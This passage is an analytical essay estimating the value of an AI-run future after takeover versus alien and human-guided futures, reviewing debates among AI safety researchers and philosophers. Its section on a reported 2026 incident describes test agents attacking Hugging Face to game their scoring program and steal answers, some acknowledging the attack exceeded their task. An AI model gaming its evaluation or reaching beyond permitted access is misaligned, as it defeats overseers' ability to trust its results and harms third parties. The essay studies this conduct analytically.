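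In the comments on Barnett's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that nearly all the value in the future will come from people or AIs who are deliberately trying to create it. He thought the minds that happen to do a civilization's work would add very little, because nobody would have designed their lives to be good. Christiano had made the same point in 2018, arguing that if an AI wants an object to exist and that object turns out to have good experiences, those experiences will probably have little value because nobody is trying to improve them.

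A simple model shows how much depends on this. Suppose a human-guided civilization spends 3% of its resources on creating good lives, roughly the share that American households give away, and an AI-run one spends nothing on it. All other resources still produce some value by accident, in both civilizations. Let k be how many times more value a unit of resources produces when somebody is trying. Then

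v(AI) / v(human) = (1/k) / [0.03 + 0.97 × (1/k)]

| Advantage of trying, k | AI that never tries | AI that spends 1% of its resources trying |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79% | 86% |
| 100 | 25% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 35% |

If k is 10, Barnett is roughly right, and it matters little who is in charge. If k is 1,000, a civilization that never tries to create good lives is almost worthless compared with one that devotes 3% of its resources to them. Greenblatt thinks that even two civilizations both trying to create good experiences, but disagreeing about which are best, could easily differ by a factor of 100 in how much good they got from the same computation. A k in the hundreds or thousands therefore doesn't seem too high.

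Barnett replied that a selfish motive does not make happiness less valuable to a utilitarian. If an AI gives itself an extremely intense good experience, this is just as valuable as creating another AI and making that one happy.

That is true, but selfish beings who don't want company will use the universe very inefficiently. Greenblatt pointed out that there are only about 10¹⁰ humans. Even Finnveden's estimate of 500 million galaxies for humanity would mean one galaxy for roughly every 16 people alive today. Sixteen people can't use a hundred billion stars to make themselves a hundred billion times happier. What happens to most of the stars would depend on what those people wanted besides their own comfort.

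Barnett then argued that if aligned AI would make a small number of humans extremely rich, a much larger population of poorer AIs might contain more happiness. Greenblatt doubted that there would be more AIs. He thought AIs trained with current methods would probably care about producing certain outcomes and not about their own experiences. In any case, he expected both human and AI consumption to be negligible next to the computation devoted to creating value.

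### Would people use the resources well?

Greenblatt gives reasons to expect humans to devote more than a few percent of the galaxies to creating value. Humans would live much longer, become far more intelligent or at least have far more intelligent advisers, and have plenty of time to reconsider what they want. Some of the richest people already devote large fractions of their wealth to what they regard as altruism.

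Trade might help even if most people never changed. Suppose 10% of the wealth belongs to people who want to create as many good lives as possible, and the other 90% to people who want status. The status-seekers would compete for things like land on Earth or the most beautiful stars, which would become very expensive. They would have little use for billions of ordinary stars, so the altruists could buy most of those cheaply.

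This argument is attractive, but it depends on what people compete for. If owning a bigger computer than your neighbour became the main sign of status, status-seekers would outbid the altruists. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely.

An AI-run civilization could gain from trade in the same way if some of its members cared about good lives. This may be less likely among AIs than among humans. Eight billion people have such varied values that some of them will probably care about any given good thing. A takeover might leave control with millions of copies of one model, all with the same aims. If that model had no interest in creating good lives, there might be no altruistic minority for the rest to trade with. Such a minority would be more likely if many different AIs took over.

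Greenblatt pointed out that if humans and ordinary AIs would both waste nearly everything, as Barnett's position implies, then a carefully designed successor with values that people of many moral views could accept would be vastly better than either. Someone who agreed with Barnett should therefore be very excited about building one, and shouldn't be indifferent about which AIs get control.

### How far do values have to drift before they are worthless?

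Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, defended Greenblatt with a toy model in comments gathered as *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies*. In the model, there are a million sets of values that somebody with human moral concepts could hold, one of which is utilitarianism. Humans hold a thousand of them, including utilitarianism, and give each the same weight. An aligned AI would therefore give utilitarianism a weight of 1/1,000.

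Now suppose a misaligned AI holds S values, drawn at random from the same million. The chance that utilitarianism is among them is S/1,000,000. If it is, it gets a weight of 1/S, so the expected weight is

(S / 1,000,000) × (1/S) = 1 / 1,000,000

In the model, the aligned AI is a thousand times better for utilitarians, even though hardly any of the humans are utilitarians. People with unusual values have more to lose than they might think if everyone's values are replaced at random, because they know their values are represented now.

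Barnett asked whether the same reasoning would count against the next generation of humans, since their values will also differ from ours. Utilitarianism, for example, barely existed 500 years ago. Shah answered that he would be unhappy if future people glorified war and slavery, but he has much more in common with future humans than with a misaligned AI, so he expects their values to be closer to his.

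A more serious problem with the toy model is that it treats utilitarianism as an accident. Barnett thinks that creating lots of good experiences is a simple idea, which many kinds of conscious beings might arrive at independently. Shah accepted that his model didn't represent his actual views on this, but he thought people become utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure and pain and have empathy for others. Barnett answered that AIs would probably feel pleasure and pain too, and doubted that empathy has much to do with being a utilitarian. Shah replied that nearly all humans have at least some empathy, so we can't learn from differences among humans what minds without empathy would value. He would put the chance that a misaligned AI has empathy near zero unless there were some specific reason to expect it.

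Barnett put the probability that aligning AI is bad, for a total utilitarian, at more than 30% and perhaps more than 40%. This seems too high even for his broad meaning of "unaligned", and much too high for the narrower claim that preventing an AI takeover is bad. He gives good reasons to think misaligned AIs could be utilitarian, but hardly any to think they are more likely to be utilitarian than humans who have had a million years to think about it.

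One difficulty for Greenblatt's side is that if small differences in values ruin nearly all the value of the future, other humans may be almost as bad as AIs. The economist Robin Hanson complains that people who worry about AI treat AIs as outsiders and want too much control over the values of the future. Joe Carlsmith rejects some of that complaint, but thinks the idea that value is fragile should make us more uncomfortable about it. Your neighbour's values might seem as strange to you as a machine's if a superintelligence followed them to their logical end. Greenblatt hopes that thoughtful people who reflect for long enough will come to agree substantially, and he expects less agreement between them and AIs. Nobody has tested either expectation. But a takeover would lose no value only if humans disagreed with each other about as much as they disagree with AIs, and their shared biology and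 history make that unlikely.

### What the agents at OpenAI wanted

An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence about what AIs do when they ignore their instructions. OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity challenges when a large group of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. According to *AI Safety* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

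METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' motives and published its findings in August. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), METR found that agents most often joined because they were curious about the program that scored their work and hoped to trick it. Some joined even though they had written that the attack was outside the scope of their task.

The agents seem to have been trying to make their success look legitimate. OpenAI reports that most of them already had the correct answer. They believed that the scoring program would also check whether they had found it by the intended method, which it didn't. Hugging Face's own forensic investigation suggested something like an attempt to steal the answers, since an agent appeared to have guessed that the solutions were stored there.

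Some behaviour is hard to explain even in this way. According to the reconstruction in *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), agents kept probing Hugging Face after they had obtained the answer key. METR suggested that the agents might have been learning about the scoring system to get higher scores, or that they might have had something like an instinct to explore whatever they could reach, or to help the group.

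These motives would lead to very different civilizations. An AI that wanted high scores might use its galaxies to protect a computer on which its score was as high as possible. This is close to a paperclip maximizer, and would be worth nothing unless high scores felt good. An AI that liked exploring might build something we would recognize as science. A total utilitarian would value this only for the explorers' experiences, which would again be a by-product, though a civilization devoted to discovery sounds better than one devoted to paperclips. An AI that wanted to help its group could produce the best or the worst of these civilizations. It might create enormous numbers of happy lives if its group included every creature that can feel, but these agents helped each other at the expense of people outside their group.

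Of these possibilities, the evidence best supports narrow aims. Wanting a good score, or at least wanting to avoid a bad one, explains why the agents cared about the scoring program and about looking legitimate. Their curiosity about how they would be scored is not quite the same as curiosity about the world. The agents showed very little sign of arbitrary aims like making paperclips, and their behaviour is easy to understand once we know what their training rewarded.

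It is much harder to say what this implies about a takeover. The agents were taking a test, so it isn't surprising that they thought about scores, just as students think about marks during an exam but may think about other things afterwards. What the agents wrote may not reveal their real reasons. More than 40% of them didn't join the attack, and we can't infer from one episode at one company how later systems will behave. Most importantly, nobody has observed what these agents would do with the resources of a galaxy. Even if they have simple drives, they might pursue other things once those are satisfied, as people do when they have enough food and approval and still write symphonies.

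The incident should therefore lower our estimate of v(AI) somewhat, because it makes aims that are indifferent to other minds look more likely than they would from training data alone. Barnett is probably right that models learn a great deal about human values from human writing, but he admitted that they might know these values without caring about them. These agents fit that description, since they could describe the limits of their task in human terms and then cross them.

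### A rough value for an AI-run future

An AI that took over would most likely have complicated aims, partly recognizable and mostly indifferent to whether anyone is happy. Greenblatt expects current training to produce "somewhat messed up and complex and specific values", and the behaviour at OpenAI fits that description better than it fits a utilitarian or a paperclip maximizer.

Suppose there is a 15% chance that such an AI would deliberately create things that thoughtful humans would value, and would do so half as well as a human-guided civilization. This contributes 0.075 to v(AI). If the other 85% of cases produce only by-products, worth 0.01 on average, the total is about 0.08. That is a third of Christiano's guess. The difference seems about right, because he was considering misaligned AIs in general and not only those that had taken control from humanity.

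The 15% is a judgment and could easily be 5% or 40%, which would make v(AI) about 0.03 or 0.2. A small chance of something terrible could also change the result substantially. If there were a 2% chance that the AI's civilization would produce suffering four times as bad, per unit of resources, as a human-guided future is good, this alone would cancel nearly all of the 0.08.

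## Would an alien civilization do better than a misaligned AI, or as well as humanity?

The estimated value of an AI-run future was roughly 0.08, on a scale where a human-guided future is worth 1. If nothing from Earth expands into space, the key figure is v(alien), the value aliens would create per unit of resources they recovered. Aliens could make up for much of the long-run loss from human extinction if v(alien) is near 1, but for almost none of it if v(alien) is near zero.

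We have never observed an alien civilization, so the evidence comes from humans (the only technological species we know of), other animals on Earth, and general facts about evolution and economics. Nate Soares and Maxime Riché have drawn very different conclusions from this evidence. Soares expects aliens to be far better than misaligned AI but far worse than humans, while Riché expects them to be almost exactly as good as humans.

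### Soares's odds

In 2022 Soares's colleague Rob Bensinger asked him how likely various outcomes were, from the best possible future to the worst, depending on who ended up in control. Soares gave his answers as odds. For aliens who had successfully aligned their own AI, they were 1:1:40:20:25:5, running from strong utopia to weak dystopia. For misaligned AI built by humans, they were 1:9 between a dull future full of experiences and a dull future with almost none. Converted to percentages, they look like this:

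| Outcome | Rough meaning | Aliens with aligned AI | Misaligned AI | Humans who never build superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | Nearly all the value the resources could produce | 1% | about 0 | 3% |
| Weak utopia | Less than that, but far better than ordinary good lives | 1% | about 0 | 15% |
| "Pretty good" | At least as good as filling space with fairly happy lives like today's | 43% | about 0 | 21% |
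| Conscious "meh" | Worse than that, no worse than empty space, many experiences | 22% | 10% | 15% |
| Unconscious "meh" | The same range of value, few or no experiences | 27% | 90% | 42% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than empty space | 5% | about 0 | 3% |

He also gave futures about as bad as physics allows less than 0.5% in every case. He called all these numbers rough, unstable and off the cuff, and said he would probably find some of them inconsistent if he thought for longer.

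The last column is also mostly about aliens, because Soares thinks that humans who gave up on superintelligence would probably lose their region of space to someone who hadn't. He puts the chance of losing it to evolved aliens at 50%, of losing it to an AI that aliens had built and lost control of at 30%, and of keeping it at 20%.

A 43% chance of a "pretty good" outcome sounds encouraging, but it may represent very little value. Suppose the best possible future is worth 1, a weak utopia 0.5, a pretty good future p, both dull futures nothing, and a weak dystopia −p. The odds for aliens with aligned AI then give an expected value of

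(1 + 0.5 + 40p − 5p) / 92

If p is 0.3, this comes to 0.13. If p is 0.1, it is 0.05, and if p is 0.01, it is only 0.02, mostly from the 2% chance of a utopia. Soares seems to think p is small. His intuition is that value drops by a large factor at each step from humans with aligned superintelligence to humans without it, then to aliens, and then to misaligned AI.

But these figures compare aliens with the best possible future, and humans may fall far short of that. If a human-guided future would reach only a fifth of the maximum, an alien future worth 0.05 of the maximum would be about a quarter as good as the human one.

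One commenter complained that the exercise was circular, since Soares defined humans with aligned superintelligence as having solved every problem involved in getting what they would ideally want. Another replied that the category for misaligned AI was less circular, because an AI that did something other than what people wanted could still do something quite similar or wildly different. That seems right, and it applies to aliens as well. The definitions guarantee that humans with aligned superintelligence do very well by human standards, but they don't settle how far misaligned AIs or aliens would fall short.

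### Why evolved minds might care about some of the same things

Soares expects aliens to share some of our values because a similar process produced them. Evolution tends to produce creatures that survive, spread and look after their young, and some of the feelings that help them do this may be common across species.

He has a more specific account of how people came to care about strangers. Our ancestors' success depended on people outside their families. Nobody could calculate how much each kindness would benefit their own genes, so fairly general goodwill worked well enough. People then developed technology so quickly that natural selection had no time to narrow that goodwill. If this combination of conditions is common, many aliens should be kind to outsiders, but if it is rare, a species might love its children and feel nothing for anyone else.

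Soares doesn't know how common it is. He tentatively guesses that most aliens would not be glad to meet us, that many would trade with us only because they couldn't kill us, and that a smaller number would be friendly.

Aliens who find it easiest to align AI might also be the least like us. Soares suggests that a hive mind species could solve the problem more easily because it wouldn't have rival groups racing each other. But such a species may never have needed to get along with strangers, and Soares himself says that wide sympathy comes from that need. So the aliens who survive the development of AI may be better organized than humans but no kinder.

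Overlap in values can also make things worse. Aliens who cared about suffering might want to prevent it or might enjoy it, while an AI with no interest in feelings would have little reason to cause suffering on purpose. Soares therefore expects conscious aliens to produce both the best and the worst of the non-human futures. He thinks sadists are rare enough that the overlap helps on average, though he admits they are possible, since some humans are sadists.

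His argument about AI is more out of date than his argument about aliens. In 2022 he imagined that developers would create the first superintelligences by rewarding systems for doing well at games chosen because they seemed to require intelligence. Developers now start by training models on an enormous amount of human writing, so a misaligned AI would know far more about human values than any alien. But the AI might have no feelings about what it had read, while an alien who had never heard of humans might still love its friends and hate being in pain. Having feelings like those of humans is stronger evidence of good aims than knowing what humans value, so aliens still seem likely to do better than a misaligned AI.

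Another commenter thought that training on human data made misaligned AI more dangerous. An AI that learned to predict people and pursued a distorted version of what it had learned might fill space with something close enough to human life to contain terrible suffering. The commenter put the chance of a weak dystopia under misaligned AI at 30%, while Soares had put it near zero. If the commenter is right, this is another reason to prefer aliens to AI.

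### Would aliens feel anything?

To a total utilitarian, an alien civilization in which nobody felt anything would be worth nothing, however much art and science it produced. Soares thinks this is a serious possibility. If his understanding of consciousness is basically right, he puts the chance that many advanced alien species are sentient at 25% to 33%. He also gives a 25% chance that his understanding contains huge mistakes. Someone who put the chance at 50% in that case would have an overall estimate of about one in three that sentience is common.

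To show that a process can be very effective without feeling anything, he imagines a time machine that performs a random sequence of actions. If the world doesn't end up full of paperclips, the machine resets time and tries another sequence. The machine never plans or learns, but the history that survives will contain factories, space probes and strong defences, because histories without them don't produce enough paperclips. An observer who saw only that history would probably assume that something intelligent strongly wanted paperclips.

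Soares also warns against inferring too much from similar behaviour. Suppose that what matters morally is people's habit of silently saying "I sneezed" after they sneeze. Seeing a dog sneeze wouldn't show that it had this habit, because the sneeze and the silent remark have different causes. Similarly, an alien might pull its hand out of a fire for the same reasons we do but still lack whatever makes burning hurt.

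The time machine shows that experience isn't logically necessary for getting results, but aliens would have evolved under limits the machine doesn't face, because they would have had to control a body in real time with a brain that used little energy. Octopuses are better evidence about aliens than about software, because aliens would also have bodies to keep alive and a history of natural selection. Soares says he has only fragments of a theory of consciousness and doesn't set them out, so there is little reason to accept his low odds over the more common view that animals as different as octopuses and crows can feel. Spacefaring aliens seem well over 50% likely to have evolved from creatures with feelings. It is harder to say whether they would keep those feelings after a billion years of redesigning themselves.

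Soares's percentages may also include value that a total utilitarian wouldn't count. He thinks the most common aliens are unconscious but have interesting civilizations, with strange cultures and long histories, and he finds it plausible that people would on reflection prefer such a civilization to empty space. If only a third of his "pretty good" futures contained anyone who could enjoy them, the chance of a future that a total utilitarian would consider pretty good would fall from 43% to about 14%. This matters less to anyone who thinks he underestimates how common sentience is.

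### Aliens who lost control of their own AI

Aliens may face the same problem with AI that humans do. Soares's wild guess is that a third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. He has no real argument beyond a sense that alignment is hard but not extremely hard, and a suspicion that many species are smarter or better coordinated than humans were when they reached our level of technology. His guess is higher than it would otherwise be because humans, the one species we can observe, seem so determined to destroy themselves.

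So some of the aliens who claimed humanity's galaxies would really be alien-built AIs. In Soares's forecast for humans without superintelligence, AIs are responsible for 30 of the 80 percentage points in which humanity loses its region, or about 38%. If m is the share of alien resources that such AIs control, then

v(alien) = (1 − m) × v(aliens in control) + m × v(alien-built AI)

An alien-built AI would probably be worth about as much to us as a human-built one, or slightly less, since it wouldn't have learned human ideas about what is good. If its value is 0.05 and m is 0.35, then v(alien) can't be much above 0.67, even if aliens who keep control are as good as humans.

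Even if aliens have no worse values than humans and are no worse at aligning AI, an alien civilization should do worse on average than a human-guided one. A human-guided civilization is under its makers' control by definition, but we don't know how likely this is for an alien one.

### Riché's case that aliens would do about as well

Riché (2025), in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, calls the opposing view the "Civ-Similarity Hypothesis". It holds that humanity's civilization creates about as much expected value per unit of resources as other expanding civilizations do. Riché suggests aliens might do 95% to 99% as well.

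Riché starts from the view that we should consider ourselves typical until we have evidence that we aren't. We can see only present-day humans, and we are bad at predicting what their descendants will do with galaxies. Even if we knew that humans were unusually kind, we wouldn't know how much of that kindness would survive a billion years of change. He concludes that we would need to find something very strange about humanity before expecting its civilization to be much better or worse than others.

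Riché then argues that a series of contests narrows down who gets to shape a spacefaring civilization. Life based on carbon and water probably produces such civilizations faster than other kinds of life, so it should claim most of the resources. It needs a planet of the right size, because one that is too small loses its air and the heat that drives its geology, while one that is too large may have crushing gravity and an atmosphere too thick for sunlight to get through. On each planet, the first species able to build advanced technology will probably dominate the rest, and he expects it to be social, live on land, eat other animals and have something like hands. Regions, countries and companies then compete until a small group of people decides what the first superintelligent AIs will do.

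Common problems might also lead aliens to similar moral ideas. Any species that builds large projects would need ways to punish members who take the benefits without doing the work, and to reward those who contribute. Anyone who hires someone else risks being deceived, which makes honesty and a good reputation valuable. Biologists have identified several ways evolution can favour cooperation, such as helping relatives and returning favours, and none of them depends on being human. Species that stayed very bad at cooperating might destroy themselves before they reached the stars, though Riché thinks such disasters narrow the range of civilizations much less than the contests do.

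This is a good argument that aliens would be recognizable in some ways, but it mostly explains how they would become capable. A species could be honest in business and excellent at preventing nuclear war and still care only about its own members. When someone suggested to Tomasik that any species able to colonize space would have to be fairly peaceful, he replied that it might have stopped fighting through authoritarian rule or strong loyalty to its own group, either of which might leave it less compassionate than people are today.

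The later contests also look a lot like descriptions of Earth. Riché speculates that the people who shape an alien civilization would be rich, highly educated and likely to live near a centre of the technology industry. That may be true of the people who will shape our civilization, but we can't check whether it holds elsewhere because we know of no other civilization.

### Is humanity typical?

Tomasik suspects that humans are more compassionate than the average species that might replace them. He thinks a civilization descended from bonobos might be kinder than ours, but one descended from chimpanzees or killer whales would probably be crueler. But he also notes that humans do well by this standard because they value compassion highly. Killer whales might judge civilizations by a different standard.

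*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes Anthony DiGiovanni, who finds evidence both for and against the view that humans would do better than aliens. Humans have extended moral concern from their own tribes to strangers and, to some extent, to other animals. But they have also committed genocides and built factory farms, and they plan violence against each other to a degree unusual among primates. He concludes that no argument about this comparison is likely to be very robust, because we have a sample of one.

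A commenter on *Alien Counterfactuals*, an online post on the subject, also thought we should assume that our society is average among expanding civilizations. But the commenter suggested that researchers could test this by using economic history and evolutionary biology to model how civilizations form, then checking whether ours is "weird". Such models might show that humans went through some stage unusually quickly or had unusually many rival states. It is less clear that anyone could use this to predict how much happiness humans' descendants would create.

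### Typical civilizations can still rate each other poorly

Suppose we did find that humanity was typical in every way. Riché's conclusion still wouldn't follow without an assumption about whose standards to use.

Suppose there are a thousand civilizations, all with aligned AI and all equally competent and kind. Each creates a value of 1 per unit of resources by its own standards, but only 0.3 by the standards of any other. Members of each civilization would be right, by their own standards, to expect a randomly chosen replacement to do only 30% as well as their own, even though none of the civilizations is special.

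Riché could answer that humans aren't likely to create what they would value on reflection either. That would bring the two closer together. Let h be the chance that a human-guided future fulfils human ideals, and suppose that otherwise it is worth the same 0.3 as an alien one. Then

v(aliens in control) / v(human) = 0.3 / [h + 0.3 × (1 − h)]

If h is 50%, aliens do 46% as well as humans. For them to do 95% as well, the bottom of Riché's range, h would have to be about 2%. His estimate therefore depends on people having almost no ability to make the future reflect their own values, or on aliens having values much closer to ours than the 0.3 used in this example.

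A human future could be worth much more than an alien one even if we are very uncertain how either would go. Suppose that 1% of all civilizations create something wonderful and the rest create nothing of value. If being human raised that chance to 2%, a human future would be twice as valuable in expectation as an alien one, although it would still almost certainly be worthless. Nobody could detect such a small difference by studying history, and the difficulty of predicting the future doesn't rule it out.

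Riché acknowledges some of this. He says his hypothesis would fail if we cared only about our own precise values, alien values varied much more than human ones, and we were fairly confident of getting what we wanted. But even a modest chance of getting what we want can make a large difference.

Riché's estimate of 95% to 99% also compares the average civilization that might expand from Earth with the average one that might expand from elsewhere. The relevant comparison here is between aliens and a human-guided future. He counts a civilization run by an AI that took over as humanity's, which is why he can discuss ways to stop a misaligned AI from expanding. Suppose misaligned AIs control a third of the civilizations in each group, and that a human-guided future is worth 1 and an AI-run one 0.08. The average civilization from Earth is then worth 0.69. Aliens who did 97% as well would be worth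 0.67, a third less than a human-guided future. Someone can therefore accept everything Riché says about similarity and still think that v(alien) is well below 1.

### The argument over steering

In March 2025 Riché put his hypotheses to the guests of an online symposium. Tremlett (2025), in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, had asked them to discuss whether it was better to reduce the chance of extinction or to improve the future if we survive.

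Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker trained in philosophy, said the similarity hypothesis seemed implausible to him. He argued that he has at least some control over what humans do, so he can steer their future towards the outcomes he considers best, but he has no control over aliens. He also thinks the best futures are far better than middling ones. Riché answered that the hypothesis is about how much value each civilization is expected to create, not how much we could change that value. John replied that he had understood this, and repeated that the human future could go in many different ways and that he could influence which way it goes.

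Riché is right that the ability to steer isn't enough to make humanity better than average, since aliens presumably have their own philosophers and grantmakers trying to steer too. The reason to favour a human future is that our reformers want roughly what we want, whereas alien reformers want whatever aliens like them consider good. John's argument gives us reason to expect human values to prevail in a human future, so the disagreement again depends on how different alien values are.

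The philosopher William MacAskill raised a different problem. He was sympathetic to the idea that we are typical, and would extend it to some degree to civilizations built by AI. But suppose Earth's civilization is worth V, and a great effort by everyone could raise this to V+ or lower it to V−. MacAskill thought it would be arbitrary to assume that the average alien civilization is worth V rather than V+ or V−. If we can change how good the future is, we should be able to judge whether humanity is doing better or worse than a random civilization would.

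For example, if half of all civilizations make a serious effort to improve their future, and this raises its value from 1 to 1.5, the average value is 1.25. Even if we start by assuming that our civilization is typical, we should expect aliens to do 83% as well as us once we learn that ours is making the effort, or 25% better than us once we learn that it isn't.

Riché replied that this wouldn't matter much as long as the differences between V, V+ and V− were small, say under 1%. He thought the differences might become large only once we understood the effects of our actions much better, which might be true of the people choosing the first superintelligence's values.

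This reply creates a problem for his argument that, if aliens would replace us with something just as good, people should switch from preventing extinction to improving whatever civilization Earth creates. If even a great effort by everyone could improve that civilization by less than 1%, switching would gain little. If the effort could improve it a lot, we have less reason to assume that humanity will end up within a few percent of the average alien civilization. He can reply that nobody can predict today which efforts will help, but then it is also hard to know what to switch to.

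John also asked Riché whether letting a misaligned AI loose would be much like leaving the universe to other civilizations. Riché said it wouldn't, because humans and aliens are both intelligent species that might build a spacefaring civilization and might align their AI, while a misaligned AI comes from a case where alignment has already failed. He considers letting one loose strongly negative. Riché and Soares therefore agree that aliens would be better than misaligned AI, though they disagree about how aliens compare with humans.

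### Is it parochial to prefer a human future?

People may be biased in favour of their own kind. A commenter on *Parfit Singer Aliens* asked whether our particular legacy matters, or whether we only think it does because evolution favoured a belief that makes us better parents and more loyal members of our tribes. From an impartial point of view, it might not matter much which intelligent species fills the galaxy, as long as its members are equally numerous and happy.

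Soares agrees with much of this. He would welcome a future full of strange artificial minds enjoying things he couldn't understand. He even thinks it would be good for humans to run into aliens, because both civilizations would be richer for it, although humans would have less space. He objects only to the idea that being open-minded means not caring who controls what.

In his example, ant-people are about to wipe out a gentler species on a planet in their territory. An open-minded person should want to protect the gentler species, preferably by offering the ant-people something in return for sparing it. A compromise between human compassion and the ant-people's lack of it would not be kind to the victims. Protecting the gentler species this way requires somebody who cares about both species, which the ant-people don't.

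Soares thinks that concern for all sentient beings is a human value. Some aliens may share it, but there is no guarantee. People with this concern don't have to be biased towards humans, just as a citizen of one country can oppose nationalism. They can prefer a human future because they expect humans to take better care of everyone else.

That is a good answer to the charge of caring only about humans, but a thoughtful ant-person could say something similar about whatever ant-people value most. The answer amounts to more than each species favoring its own side only if it matters that human concern includes the ant-people while theirs doesn't include us. Many people think it does matter. The answer also depends on humans living up to this concern, which Soares expects but factory farming gives some reason to doubt.

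### Moral realism and a rough value for v(alien)

Much of the disagreement is about metaethics, the study of what morality is. Moral realists think there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone wants. Anti-realists think moral standards ultimately come from the attitudes of the beings who hold them.

Anti-realists have a reason to expect less from aliens. Finnveden observed in 2019 that other humans are more likely to share your values because you are human, though he wasn't sure how strong this effect was, since different species might converge on some of the same goals. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* similarly argues that what people would want on reflection probably depends partly on human culture and how human brains work, so humans should prefer a future run by their own descendants.

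A moral realist has no reason to assume that human opinions are the right standard. If there are moral truths, aliens may be at least as likely as we are to find them. If every sufficiently reflective mind would act on those truths, a misaligned AI might too, and an AI takeover would lose much less value than it seems to. But if a mind can know what is right and not care, evolved beings with sympathy may be more likely to act on moral truths than an AI without it. This second version of realism fits Riché's view best, because it makes aliens similar to humans without making misaligned AI similar too.

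Soares rejects moral realism, and adds that he wouldn't adopt values just because they were written into the universe. He argues that if humans found a pile of sand on some planet that happened to spell out goals in Morse code, they would have no reason to adopt those goals. A realist would answer that moral truths, unlike messages in sand, are supposed to be reasons that already apply to us.

Total utilitarians fall somewhere in between. Barnett's point that their standard is a simple idea also applies to aliens with feelings. But total utilitarians know that some humans already accept that standard, while they can only guess whether any aliens do.

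Suppose there is a 40% chance that aliens who kept control of their AI would do as well as humans, either because there are moral truths that both might follow or because evolved minds tend to agree after enough thought. In the other 60% of cases, suppose they do a quarter as well, which is close to what Soares's odds imply if people would achieve a fifth of what is possible. Aliens in control would then be worth 0.55. With 35% of alien resources in the hands of misaligned AIs worth 0.05,

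v(alien) = 0.65 × 0.55 + 0.35 × 0.05 ≈ 0.38

This makes aliens nearly five times as good as a misaligned AI from Earth, but less than half as good as humans. The result would be 0.2 with a 20% chance of agreement and aliens who otherwise did a tenth as well as humans, and 0.6 with an 80% chance of agreement and aliens who otherwise did half as well. Averaging over moral theories this way assumes that a human-guided future is worth the same under each theory, and there is no agreed way to check that.

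## How good is the human-guided future that averting takeover preserves?

On a scale where a human-guided future is worth 1, a misaligned AI's civilization scored about 0.08 and an alien one about 0.38. Both figures are fractions of the human future's value, so they don't show whether that future would be worth much.

Suppose instead that the best future humanity could realistically reach is worth 1 and an empty universe is worth 0. If an AI-run future is worth 0.008 and a human-guided one 0.5, a takeover reduces the future's value by 0.492. The loss is 0.092 if the human-guided future is worth 0.1, and only 0.002 if it is worth 0.01. If humans would do more harm than good, a takeover might be an improvement.

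The value of the AI-run future might change along with that of the human one. If humans fell short because happy minds were very hard to build, the AI's civilization would probably contain fewer of them too, and the ratio of the two futures' values might hardly change.

### How a wonderful future could fall short

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, expects a human future to achieve less than 10% of the value it could, even if it avoids every catastrophe. The series, which he wrote partly with Fin Moorhouse, defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. It measures value by comparing futures with gambles, so a future is worth half as much as the best one if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best one and extinction.

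MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, all happy and free, with no war and very little animal suffering. Most people would be delighted with it. But the reachable universe has at least 10²¹ stars, and with ten billion people around each, it could hold at least 10³¹ people at a time, 10²⁰ times as many. A total utilitarian would have to consider the common-sense utopia almost worthless by comparison.

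A civilization that filled the galaxies could still get something important wrong. It might treat digital minds as property and leave them much worse off than they could be. It might give them full voting rights and let them outvote humans, which would be a disaster if something about human values is especially important. Or it might fill space with machines in constant bliss, which would be close to ideal if only experience matters but close to worthless if a good life also needs knowledge and friendship. These disputes would matter a great deal to people who could design minds from scratch, though they matter little today because health and money help people on almost any theory of well-being.

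If the effects of such choices multiply, one bad mistake can destroy most of the future's value. Suppose that value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average product is about 0.03. A future better than 999 in 1,000 others has a value of about 0.48, so the average future is about 6.5% as valuable.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. A civilization wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably do better on other questions too. If all five factors always had the same value, the average product would be 0.17, more than five times the average under independence.

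*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* raises a different objection, that multiplying factors between 0 and 1 can never represent a future worse than nothing. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026), Moorhouse explained that he and MacAskill left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because they thought such futures were very unlikely or safe to ignore. He also warned against taking a low percentage to mean a bleak future, since a world that achieved a hundred-thousandth of what was possible could still be far better than today's, and its joys would be just as real.

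The size of the shortfall also depends on how much better the best uses of resources are than good ones. *Beyond Existential Risk* leaves open whether they are a thousand times better. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests that a few experiences might be worth far more than the rest. But most people would probably refuse to swap ten years as good as the best moments of their lives for three days of the best possible experience and ten neutral years. They should accept if the best possible experience is more than about 1,200 times better than those moments. Their refusal is only weak evidence that it isn't, because nobody knows what the best possible experience would be like.

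### Would people come to agree?

An outcome can be rare among the possibilities and still be likely if people aim for it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers build them to fly. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) therefore examines whether future people would aim for the best outcomes. Most people with power would have to reach an accurate view of what makes a future good and want to bring that future about.

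People already agree about a lot, but mainly about things that are useful for almost any goal. They also haven't thought about ethics for very long, so their views may not have had time to diverge. Their agreement now doesn't mean they would still agree after much more reflection.

Past moral progress isn't very reassuring either, because many oppressed groups won better treatment by protesting and organizing. Chickens, people who don't yet exist, and digital servants designed never to complain can't do that.

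Superintelligent advisers could correct mistakes about facts and logic. But politicians today choose advisers who share their outlook, and people might do the same with AI. Having everything they need might not make people altruistic, either. Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. This share is higher than the one Barnett cited for American households, but it is still small.

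People may also fail to converge on the same values, whether or not there are moral truths. If there are, they may be so strange that people who learn them don't care, or that people avoid learning them. If there are none, it is hard to see why people who start with different values would come to agree. Even two utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently.

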